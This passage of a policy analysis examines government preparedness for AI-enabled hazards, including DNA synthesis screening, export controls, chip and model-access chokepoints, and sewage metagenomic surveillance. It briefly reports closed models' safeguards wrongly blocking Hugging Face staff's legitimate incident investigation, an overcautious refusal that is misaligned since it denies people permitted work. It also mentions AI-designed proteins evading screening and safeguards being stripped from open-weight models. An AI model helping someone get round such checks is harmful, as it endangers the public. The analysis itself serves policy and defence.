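The case for building capacity now assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI could do or how best to manage it. It also assumes that the AI's military uses would be important enough to make some government oversight inevitable, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the AI exists.

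Winter and Bullock propose that AI companies report safety information to government and publish the parts that are not sensitive, and that independent auditors check it. The law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers. Governments would test advanced models, set security standards to prevent their theft, and recruit more experts, perhaps including a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. They leave out wider emergency powers because governments could abuse them.

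Some of these measures would take little effort. By one estimate, an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. These measures would help most against hazards that depend on advanced AI. A government tester might discover before a model's release that the model can design a new poison or break into a power company's network, but would learn little about a factory making armed drones with older software.

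More radically, Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital that governments put into such measures. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it a thousand times over. That is true only if a successful measure is worth 20,000 times its cost, because 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. A billion-dollar programme would have to produce benefits worth $20 trillion. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but a measure can have "some positive impact" on a huge problem and still achieve very little.

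This argument also doesn't help a government divide its budget. The same case applies to vaccine factories and network security, and a government can't spend almost without limit on all of them. Ordinary disaster preparedness competes for the same money. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated that $1 spent on it in the United States prevents about $15 of future damage. To match that return, a measure with a 5% chance of working would need to be worth 300 times its cost if it worked. The estimate comes from natural disasters, which happen often enough to leave records, so it is weak evidence about the return on preparing for a hazard that has never occurred.

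An option is worth buying only up to a certain price. In the invented example with the slow hazard, that price is 12 for the small capacity if p is 0.3. More money can't always buy more capacity. Private AI salaries can be many times what governments pay, and Winter and Bullock say that larger budgets are necessary but not sufficient. Political capital is also scarce, since by their count Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023.

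Their argument does support a large increase from a low base. They report that Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they consider even the British figure far too low. A government could agree and still compare the benefit of spending its next pound on AI testing with that of spending it on hospital ventilation.

Deciding when to use the capacity is the harder problem. In a shorter article published in July, Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when AI is advanced enough to require regulation. Such disagreement could remove much of an option's value. In the example with the slow hazard and p at 0.4, the full capacity is worth 2. The small one is worth 6, but only if the government always recognises the hazard and expands the capacity in time. If the small capacity prevents nothing when the government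 fails to do this, and the full capacity needs no later decision, building in full is better when the chance of the government expanding in time is below three in four.

Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a stated condition is met, which could prevent a long argument during a crisis. But such conditions go out of date. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind one of the world's best reasoning systems. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such thresholds, which is quicker than passing a new law. Updating thresholds would not help with a hazard nobody has listed, because no one could write a condition for it in advance.

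### Keeping an unused capacity alive

A capacity bought now must still work when the hazard arrives, perhaps many years later. If a vaccine team has no outbreak to work on, experienced members may leave, equipment will age, and suppliers may switch to other products. In the example, upkeep of 1 a year for ten years would double the cost of the small capacity to 20, and raise the minimum p at which it is worth buying from 0.25 to 0.5. Skipping the upkeep would save money, but the expansion would start later and prevent less, as it also does when the hazard is faster.

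Politicians have little incentive to pay for preparedness. Healy and Malhotra compared spending records with election results and found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reported that 3% of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010 went to preparedness and 97% to relief. When preparation succeeds, voters see an ordinary year, and a team that has gone ten years without an emergency is easy to cut.

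The research Route Fifty described suggests that people oppose preparedness spending because they don't know about or misunderstand its benefits, rather than because they have never experienced a disaster. Better information might therefore increase support. A government can also choose capacities that people use in ordinary years. A laboratory that tests for seasonal influenza keeps its staff in practice, and doctors would notice if it closed. An institute that tests advanced AI is less protected from closure, since Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would become redundant if AI progress stalled.

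## How DNA synthesis screening works

Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA often send its sequence to a specialist supplier and receive the molecule by post. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before the product ships. Companies that screen orders get practice every working day, whereas a vaccine team may go ten years without an outbreak. The same checks apply to RNA, and the rules use the term "nucleic acids" for both.

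### From order to shipment

Suppose a university laboratory orders one gene from a dangerous virus to test a vaccine. The supplier first confirms that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for the DNA. Other people may also handle the DNA, so ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary of US government guidance, recommends checking every recipient of a risky sequence.

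Software then compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or to toxins. If it finds none, the supplier can make the product. The vaccine laboratory's order would produce a match, because its gene comes from a listed virus.

A match is weak evidence of bad intent, since people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need pieces of dangerous viruses. The company selling the synthetic DNA therefore has to investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. Gammack describes this process from the company's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If the customer is at a university, a published vaccine project and confirmation from the university's safety officer would probably be enough for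 the company to approve the order.

If the answers are unconvincing, the supplier refuses the order and can report it. Under a US policy of November 2026, the screening service will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

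The last step is to record the order and keep the record for at least eight years, as the new policy requires. Records matter most when a dangerous sequence gets through screening and later turns up in an outbreak, because investigators can then search old orders for its source. An open letter of June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), adds that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know it could be traced to them.

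### Why governments focus on suppliers

An AI system can design a DNA sequence, but the design is only text until someone makes the molecule. In August 2026, for example, *Science* published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, and nobody could have known that they worked without building them. A government cannot watch every laboratory or chatbot conversation, but it can more easily check the far fewer companies that make DNA to order. This makes synthesis a chokepoint, meaning a service that a dangerous project needs and few suppliers provide.

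*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily, and outsiders would be unable to tell which companies might let a bad order through.

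Secrecy about which companies screen matters. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognised a given dangerous sequence, a buyer who picked a company at random would have a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of being caught. A buyer who knew which companies did not screen could avoid nearly all of that risk.

Suppliers bear most of the cost of screening. Gammack says that screening is expensive to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down sales, and that a competitor that skips it may win the business. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost modest, but says that some companies in the United States and many elsewhere avoid screening to save money. Both can be right, because even a small cost may decide who wins an order when the products are otherwise the same.

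### Gaps in the checks

The simplest gap is that many suppliers don't have to screen. The larger suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

A buyer might also split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, raised this problem when the November policy appeared, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Suppliers could spot such orders only by sharing information, but they are reluctant to do so because a customer's sequences may be commercial secrets.

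Benchtop synthesizers let customers print DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it from a supplier. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, but many older ones are already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the November policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange these older machines. She also noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch.

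Finally, screening against a list of known threats works less well when a design is unlike anything on the list. In October 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past suppliers' screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the tests were run on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Before the paper came out, screening companies wrote and distributed fixes that greatly improved detection but did not catch every design.

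The episode is an encouraging sign that the industry can repair known flaws quickly. But the researchers found this flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it, and they gave the companies time to respond. Someone also has to pay for the next repair and make sure every supplier installs it.

One longer-term answer is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. A federal standard was due to make that change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the standard. Predicting function from sequence is hard, and a company deciding on an order this week needs a rule it can use.

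### American policy from 2010 to 2026

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be dangerous as well as useful. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American response. Private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s. The government published its first guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, and revised it in 2023.

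The White House added a financial incentive in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone receiving federal money for life-science research would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from companies that followed the new framework. Companies that ignored it would lose customers, so the government did not have to regulate them directly.

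The framework grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order giving the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, describes the order's call for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover research without federal funding.

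The 90 days passed without a replacement. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the science office to ask whether one existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the service had "not been able to determine" whether the government had revised or replaced the framework.

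The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and comes fully into force in October 2027, about 29 months after Trump's order. The leading suppliers had already been carrying out the measure voluntarily for years. If a familiar measure takes this long, a government can't expect to introduce an unfamiliar one after a new hazard has appeared.

### The November policy and the Senate bill

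The new policy keeps the link to federal money but adds checks on suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on their own statements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, will verify screening software and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

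The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals unless they take federal research money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimates that 75% of American life-science research had federal funding in late 2024. Someone planning an attack could still buy privately from a supplier that doesn't screen, so the policy wouldn't necessarily stop 75% of dangerous orders.

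A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would close much of this gap. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026.

| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Every company selling synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States |
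| Checks on suppliers | NIST verifies the software and tests suppliers | Audits, and test orders at random intervals |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Permanence | A later administration can revise it | Only Congress could repeal it |

The bill also addresses split orders. Suppliers would send information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system, in a form that protects customers' privacy, and the system would look for pieces that belong together.

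The signatories of the June 2026 open letter asked Congress to make screening and record keeping mandatory before the end of its session. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American DNA companies, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the two groups that organised the letter. The signatories call the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed", but argue that the case for screening doesn't depend on it, because scientists and governments had recognised the danger decades earlier.

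Congress had not acted by 12 November. That day, NTI urged it to merge S. 3741 with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The Senate bill gives the Commerce Department a year to write the regulations, so even if Congress follows that timetable, a legal duty to screen might not take effect until 2028.

### Britain and the European Union

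The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening across the European Union if the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American effort with these initiatives and another in New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. This is plausible for companies that sell a lot to the United States, but suppliers with no American customers would not have that incentive.

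### Would mandatory screening drive customers away?

Screening takes up the time of researchers, most of whom are harmless. Esvelt, who welcomed the November policy, expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. Customers who dislike the delay might move to suppliers that don't screen orders. Responsible companies would then lose money, and dangerous orders would still go through.

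Supporters of a law reply that this already happens under voluntary rules, and that requiring every supplier to screen would remove the advantage of not screening. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) adds that free software has made compliance much cheaper. S. 3741 would also let suppliers offer faster review to established institutions such as accredited universities, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

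The reply is convincing for competition within the United States, and it explains why many suppliers want the law, but it is weaker for foreign trade. The bill covers foreign companies that sell to Americans, but a laboratory abroad could still buy from a supplier in its own region that doesn't screen orders. NTI wants the final law to also cover American companies' sales to foreign customers. This would make it harder to buy dangerous sequences from American companies, but some of those customers might buy elsewhere instead.

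ARI also cites an analysis for Britain that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. The figure depends heavily on an assumption about how likely attacks with synthetic DNA are, because they have almost no history from which to estimate this. It still suggests that screening needn't prevent many attacks to be worthwhile. Gronvall supports screening as one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

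### Screening against the six hazards

Screening helps most against engineered pathogens, because someone who builds one from a design has to get the DNA from somewhere. It would do much less to stop a state that can make its own DNA. Checking orders against lists of natural sequences offers little protection against mirror bacteria, though suppliers could also watch for orders of mirror-image molecules. Screening covers some toxins that living things produce, but a chemist can make a new poison without any DNA.

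Screening does nothing against cyber-attack or autonomous weapons. Against a hazard nobody has listed, it would help only if the hazard required synthetic DNA, and perhaps only afterwards, when investigators knew what to look for in the records. It is therefore a fairly inexpensive bet on biological hazards rather than a no-regret preparation for all six hazards. A government that paid for it would still need other preparations for a power grid failure.

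## Whether supply controls carry over from one technology to another

A government could look for a chokepoint like DNA synthesis in each of the other dangerous technologies and control access to it. How well this works depends on four conditions.

- The item is necessary. Controlling an ingredient achieves little if a weapon-maker can leave it out.
- Few suppliers provide it. Officials can check ten companies properly, but not ten thousand.
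- Someone can tell dangerous use from ordinary use. Otherwise sellers must either turn away harmless customers or serve dangerous ones.
- Substitutes are slow to appear. If buyers can find another source within a year, the control gives about a year's protection.

Few items meet all four. The table gives rough judgements for four kinds of item that governments already control.

| Item | Necessary? | Few suppliers? | Dangerous use easy to recognise? | Substitutes slow? |
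|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium and plutonium | Yes | Yes, nearly all of them governments | Mostly | Yes, none in 80 years |
| Ingredients of known chemical weapons | For those weapons | No | Sometimes | No, other poisons exist |
| Advanced AI chips | For training the largest models | Yes | No | By a few years |
| Parts for small drones | No single part is | No, though most are in China | No | No |

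### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb. Producing either takes a large and expensive plant.

Under a treaty in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the plant's accounts. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

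In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb. Inspections explain at most part of this, because many countries never wanted the bomb or relied on an ally that had it.

The best-known failures happened mostly outside the nuclear material accounts. Iraq enriched uranium at undeclared sites, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA responded to the Iraqi case with a stronger agreement in 1997. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places and look for traces of uranium, but only in countries that accept it.

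### Chemical weapons

Chemicals are harder to control because industry uses so many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists particular chemicals in three schedules, from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to ingredients that factories buy by the tonne. Countries declare their work with these chemicals, and inspectors visit the sites.

The convention also has a general purpose criterion, which makes any toxic chemical a weapon if someone intends to use it as one. The ban therefore extends beyond the chemicals on the schedules, which determine only what inspectors routinely check.

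Chemicals that were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, have been used as weapons. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that member states did not agree to add to the schedules until November 2019. The attack was already illegal. In Syria, international investigators concluded that the air force had dropped chlorine on towns. Chlorine is on no schedule because water companies and factories everywhere need it.

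Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, but the treaty does less to stop a small group that buys ordinary ingredients. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had bought its supplies through front companies.

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about 40 governments, tries to stop such purchases across borders. It began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with imported ingredients. Members keep common lists of chemicals and equipment that need an export licence. They also agree to consult any member that has refused a sale before approving the same sale. A buyer can still look for a supplier in a country outside the group.

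Control lists will probably fall further behind as AI improves. In 2022 researchers reported that drug-discovery software, set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, had proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours. A chemist would still have to make most of them, but no committee could assess that many for listing.

### Advanced AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But the same chip can train a translation service or a hacking system, so officials judge a sale mainly by the customer.

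Customers can get around export controls on chips in several ways. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes an alleged scheme to smuggle servers worth $2.5 billion to China through intermediaries. Chinese companies have also bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department had to clarify that its licence rule, in place since 2023, covered those purchases too (Quartz, 2026). A company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any.

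A rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips among them. Exporters must also find out who the data centre's owners are and how it checks its customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the government presumes the exporter knew it would exceed the limit.

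American policy has changed direction repeatedly. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). By early December Nvidia had stopped selling the chip there, and congressional leaders had agreed to add three tougher bills, which were not yet law, to the annual defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills would block sales of the newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, further restrict chip-making tools and require a way of tracking exported chips.

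Tracking would bring chip controls closer to nuclear inspections, but perhaps not close enough. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections, and that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Inspections are also just one of several options in the bill, and the Commerce Department could choose electronic location checks instead. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its location software and would visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

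China is also developing substitutes. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* cites an average of outside estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Huawei did not plan to release an individual chip close to the H200's performance until the end of 2027. The controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese companies' chipmaking by a few years, and their use of chips by less.

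### Drone parts and printed guns

A small drone needs motors, a battery, a radio, a camera and a circuit board to steer it. Hobbyists, farmers and film crews buy the same parts. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among exporting countries, applies its strictest limits to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A quadcopter carrying a grenade is far below those thresholds.

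After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned sales to Russia of many electronic parts that investigators had found in Russian weapons. Investigators kept finding these parts in newly built drones, because traders in other countries resold them. China, which makes most parts for small drones, restricted some exports from 2023. The controls may have raised prices and caused delays, but both armies were soon using drones in enormous numbers.

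Weapons that people can print at home are even harder to control. In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published a design for a plastic pistol. The State Department had the file taken down within days, but people had already downloaded it about 100,000 times, and anyone with a copy could pass it on.

### What a government can reuse

The people and legal powers behind a control list can often deal with a new item, but the list itself is specific to its technology. Lists of centrifuge parts or nerve agents do not help control drones or chips.

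The clearest example of a control that carries over is the catch-all clause, which requires a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows it is meant for a forbidden use or the government says so. The United States adopted such clauses in the early 1990s, mainly because of chemical, biological and missile programmes. In August 2022 US officials used the same kind of power to stop Nvidia, by letter, from selling its best AI chips to China, about six weeks before they published a rule that listed the chips. China added a catch-all for civilian drones in 2024, banning the export of even unlisted models for military use.

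Record keeping can carry over as well. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors in Iraq learned from suppliers' records that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria. The nutrients were an ordinary laboratory product, but the quantity was suspicious because it was far more than Iraq's hospitals needed. The inspectors asked where the rest had gone, as a nuclear inspector would ask about missing plutonium, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme.

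Checks on customers are similar whether the product is DNA or computing power. An existing licensing office can also take on new technologies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already controlled exports of chemicals and aircraft parts when chips became a concern, so the United States did not have to set up a new agency.

These cases are some evidence that general capacity can work against a hazard its builders did not plan for. But a catch-all clause helps only if someone has recognised the danger and exporters obey. An inspector trained in chemical plants would need help to recognise a disguised data centre. A government could prepare for this by employing a few generalists who know how to run inspections and keeping a list of specialists they can call on.

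### Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Robots do much of the work, and some of these laboratories handle both chemistry and biology. In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on the AI model GPT-4, which planned chemical reactions and ran some of them on automated equipment. An attacker who got the missing knowledge from AI might be able to use a cloud laboratory for the physical work.

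That makes these services a possible shared chokepoint. There are still few of them, and a cloud laboratory has the full set of instructions, the materials and often the results, whereas a DNA supplier sees only a sequence. The laboratory could check customers as DNA suppliers do, keep records for investigators and have a person review unusual experiments.

An attacker doesn't need a cloud laboratory, since a trained chemist or biologist can work by hand. Dangerous experiments also share most of their steps with ordinary ones, and a customer might send each step to a different company. Laboratory robots are likely to get cheaper, so more people will be able to own them. Thousands of contract research companies already do similar work without calling themselves cloud laboratories, and a rule that left them out would be easy to avoid.

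Checks on cloud laboratories would therefore work mainly against people with little skill of their own. Stopping them would still be useful, because they are the group AI helps most. Starting checks now would also be easier than adding them later, when the industry is larger and customers are used to working without them.

### Model access as the most general chokepoint

If AI causes the hazards to arrive close together, limiting access to the most capable models might hold back all of them, because the same models are strong in several dangerous fields. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and that in 2025 they began completing cyber tasks that normally require ten years' experience.

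Only a few companies make the best models, and most keep them closed, so customers use them through the companies' computers. These companies can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

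The company can't always tell who is dangerous, though. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, its staff tried to use closed models to help investigate. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot monitor what people do with it or take it back, and users can often remove its safeguards. People can therefore use it in place of a closed model, so how much protection comes from limiting access to a closed model depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears.

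AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows what the model could do against a well-protected company.

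The research organisation Epoch AI gives similar figures. Its *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail by 6 to 7 months on cyber. For general capability, it found that the lag averaged four months between January and late May. These estimates rely on different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

Open models may lag closed ones by more than four months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. The newest closed models may also be harder to match. In July, a British and American assessment gave the open-weight Kimi K3 an overall cyber score of 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). AISI warns against applying its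 cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in helping someone design a pathogen could be quite different.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that, because open models have progressed, governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from criminals. An attacker doesn't need the best model. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

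But a delay of several months still has value if defenders use it. A company can repair software in that time, so restricting the release of a model that is good at hacking can be worthwhile. Four to seven months is too short to build a vaccine factory. It is also too short for most legislation, as the 15-month delay to the American DNA policy shows. Nor do the delays add up, because the time defenders have starts over with each new model.

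Open-weight developers could lengthen it. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, removed data about hacking from the training of its K3.1 Pro model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company had verified these results, and the safer version still beat its predecessor. Governments have done little to require such steps. The White House's voluntary review of advanced models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The November chip rule also removed a never-enforced American export control on the weights of the most advanced models.

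A ban on open-weight models would also have drawbacks. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. And a ban would work only if China joined, since the leading open-weight models come from there.

### How much supply controls help against each hazard

Mirror bacteria may be the best remaining candidate for an item control. Building one would probably require long mirror-image proteins and DNA strands, which few companies can make and few customers want. The control would have to cover only these complex molecules, because some simpler mirror-image molecules have ordinary uses in medicine. For engineered pathogens, checks on cloud laboratories could supplement DNA screening, but a skilled team could avoid both.

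A catch-all clause is more useful than a list against new chemical agents because it covers poisons that nobody has named, but it will still miss a buyer whose order looks ordinary. Cyber-attacks need no special material, so the main supply control available is to limit access to models, which delays attacks by months. Controls on parts would do little to stop mass-produced autonomous weapons. Limits on new models would also do little, because older software can already steer a drone.

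An AI company's safeguards may not recognise a hazard that is missing from control lists. A government with a catch-all clause and a working licensing office could still restrict sales within weeks of identifying the danger, provided the hazard depends on goods that someone has to buy. The clause and the office cost little and are useful in ordinary years, so they are closer to no-regret preparations than any control on a single item.

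## Detecting an outbreak or release without knowing what to look for

An attacker who gets past every supply control may still do less harm if someone notices the release early. But most disease surveillance looks for particular germs. PCR, the standard laboratory test, copies a short stretch of genetic material that its designers chose in advance, so it detects only the germ they had in mind. When a new virus appears, scientists have to read its genome, design a test and distribute it. *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada* gives this delay as a reason testing sewage for a new virus may achieve little in the first waves of an outbreak.

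Pathogen-agnostic methods can detect pathogens that nobody specified in advance. The most mature is metagenomic sequencing, as Sakkos, Saint-John and colleagues explain in *Agnostic capture of pathogens for the detection and diagnostics of emerging threats* (2026). This technique reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for chosen organisms.

### From sample to alarm

Most programmes start with sewage. A bottle from a large treatment plant can contain material from a million people, without any of them having to visit a clinic. Aircraft toilets are another source. Airports empty the tanks of many flights through a few shared machines, where an automatic sampler can collect waste from a whole day's arrivals. Nasal swabs contain much less unrelated material, but someone has to recruit each volunteer. SecureBio, an American non-profit, collects swabs at public places around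 Boston.

The next step is to remove background genetic material. Human viruses account for only about one sequence in 10,000 in the sewage that CASPER, a group of American laboratories, has sequenced. Most of the rest comes from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer pipes. Technicians concentrate the viruses and remove ribosomal RNA, a part of every cell's protein-making machinery that would otherwise make up much of the data. The sequencing machine then produces millions or billions of reads, each the sequence of one short fragment. Software discards duplicates and sorts the remaining reads by the organism they resemble.

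Analysts then have to pick out anything dangerous. Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* describes two ways to do this. One is to check whether the sequence itself resembles a dangerous family of viruses or shows signs of genetic engineering. This can work with a single sample and should produce fairly few false alarms, but an attacker who knew the software's criteria could design around them.

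The other way is to count how often each sequence appears from week to week and raise the alarm when one keeps becoming more common. An attacker would find this much harder to avoid, because a pathogen has to spread to cause a pandemic. But harmless sequences can become more common too. Sewage contains plant viruses from people's food, for example, so a change in what a city eats might look like the start of an outbreak. Counting also requires frequent samples from the same place, which makes it more expensive.

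In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm suggests using AI for the first round of checks. One model would pick a few hundred unusual sequences out of billions, and another would predict the shapes of the proteins they encode. An AI agent would then alert a human if, say, one of the proteins resembled the one that influenza uses to infect cells. This might catch a virus whose genes look new but whose proteins work in a familiar way.

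### How many reads it takes to notice a virus

The main published estimates come from Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, which appeared in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2025. They combined sequencing data from earlier studies with public health records to estimate RA(1%), the share of reads that come from a virus in a week when 1% of people catch it. If a laboratory produces N reads from a week's sewage, and I is the percentage of people who catch the virus that week, then

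expected reads = N × RA(1%) × I.

In a week when 1% of people in Northern California caught the COVID-19 virus, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the sequencing reads from the region's sewage, or one in four million, should come from the virus. A billion reads should therefore include about 240 from the virus at that infection rate, but only two or three if 0.01% of people caught it that week.

Suppose the alarm goes off once the laboratory has found 100 reads from the virus, counting from the start of the outbreak. Each week's reads are proportional to that week's new infections, so the running total is proportional to C, the percentage of people who have caught the virus so far:

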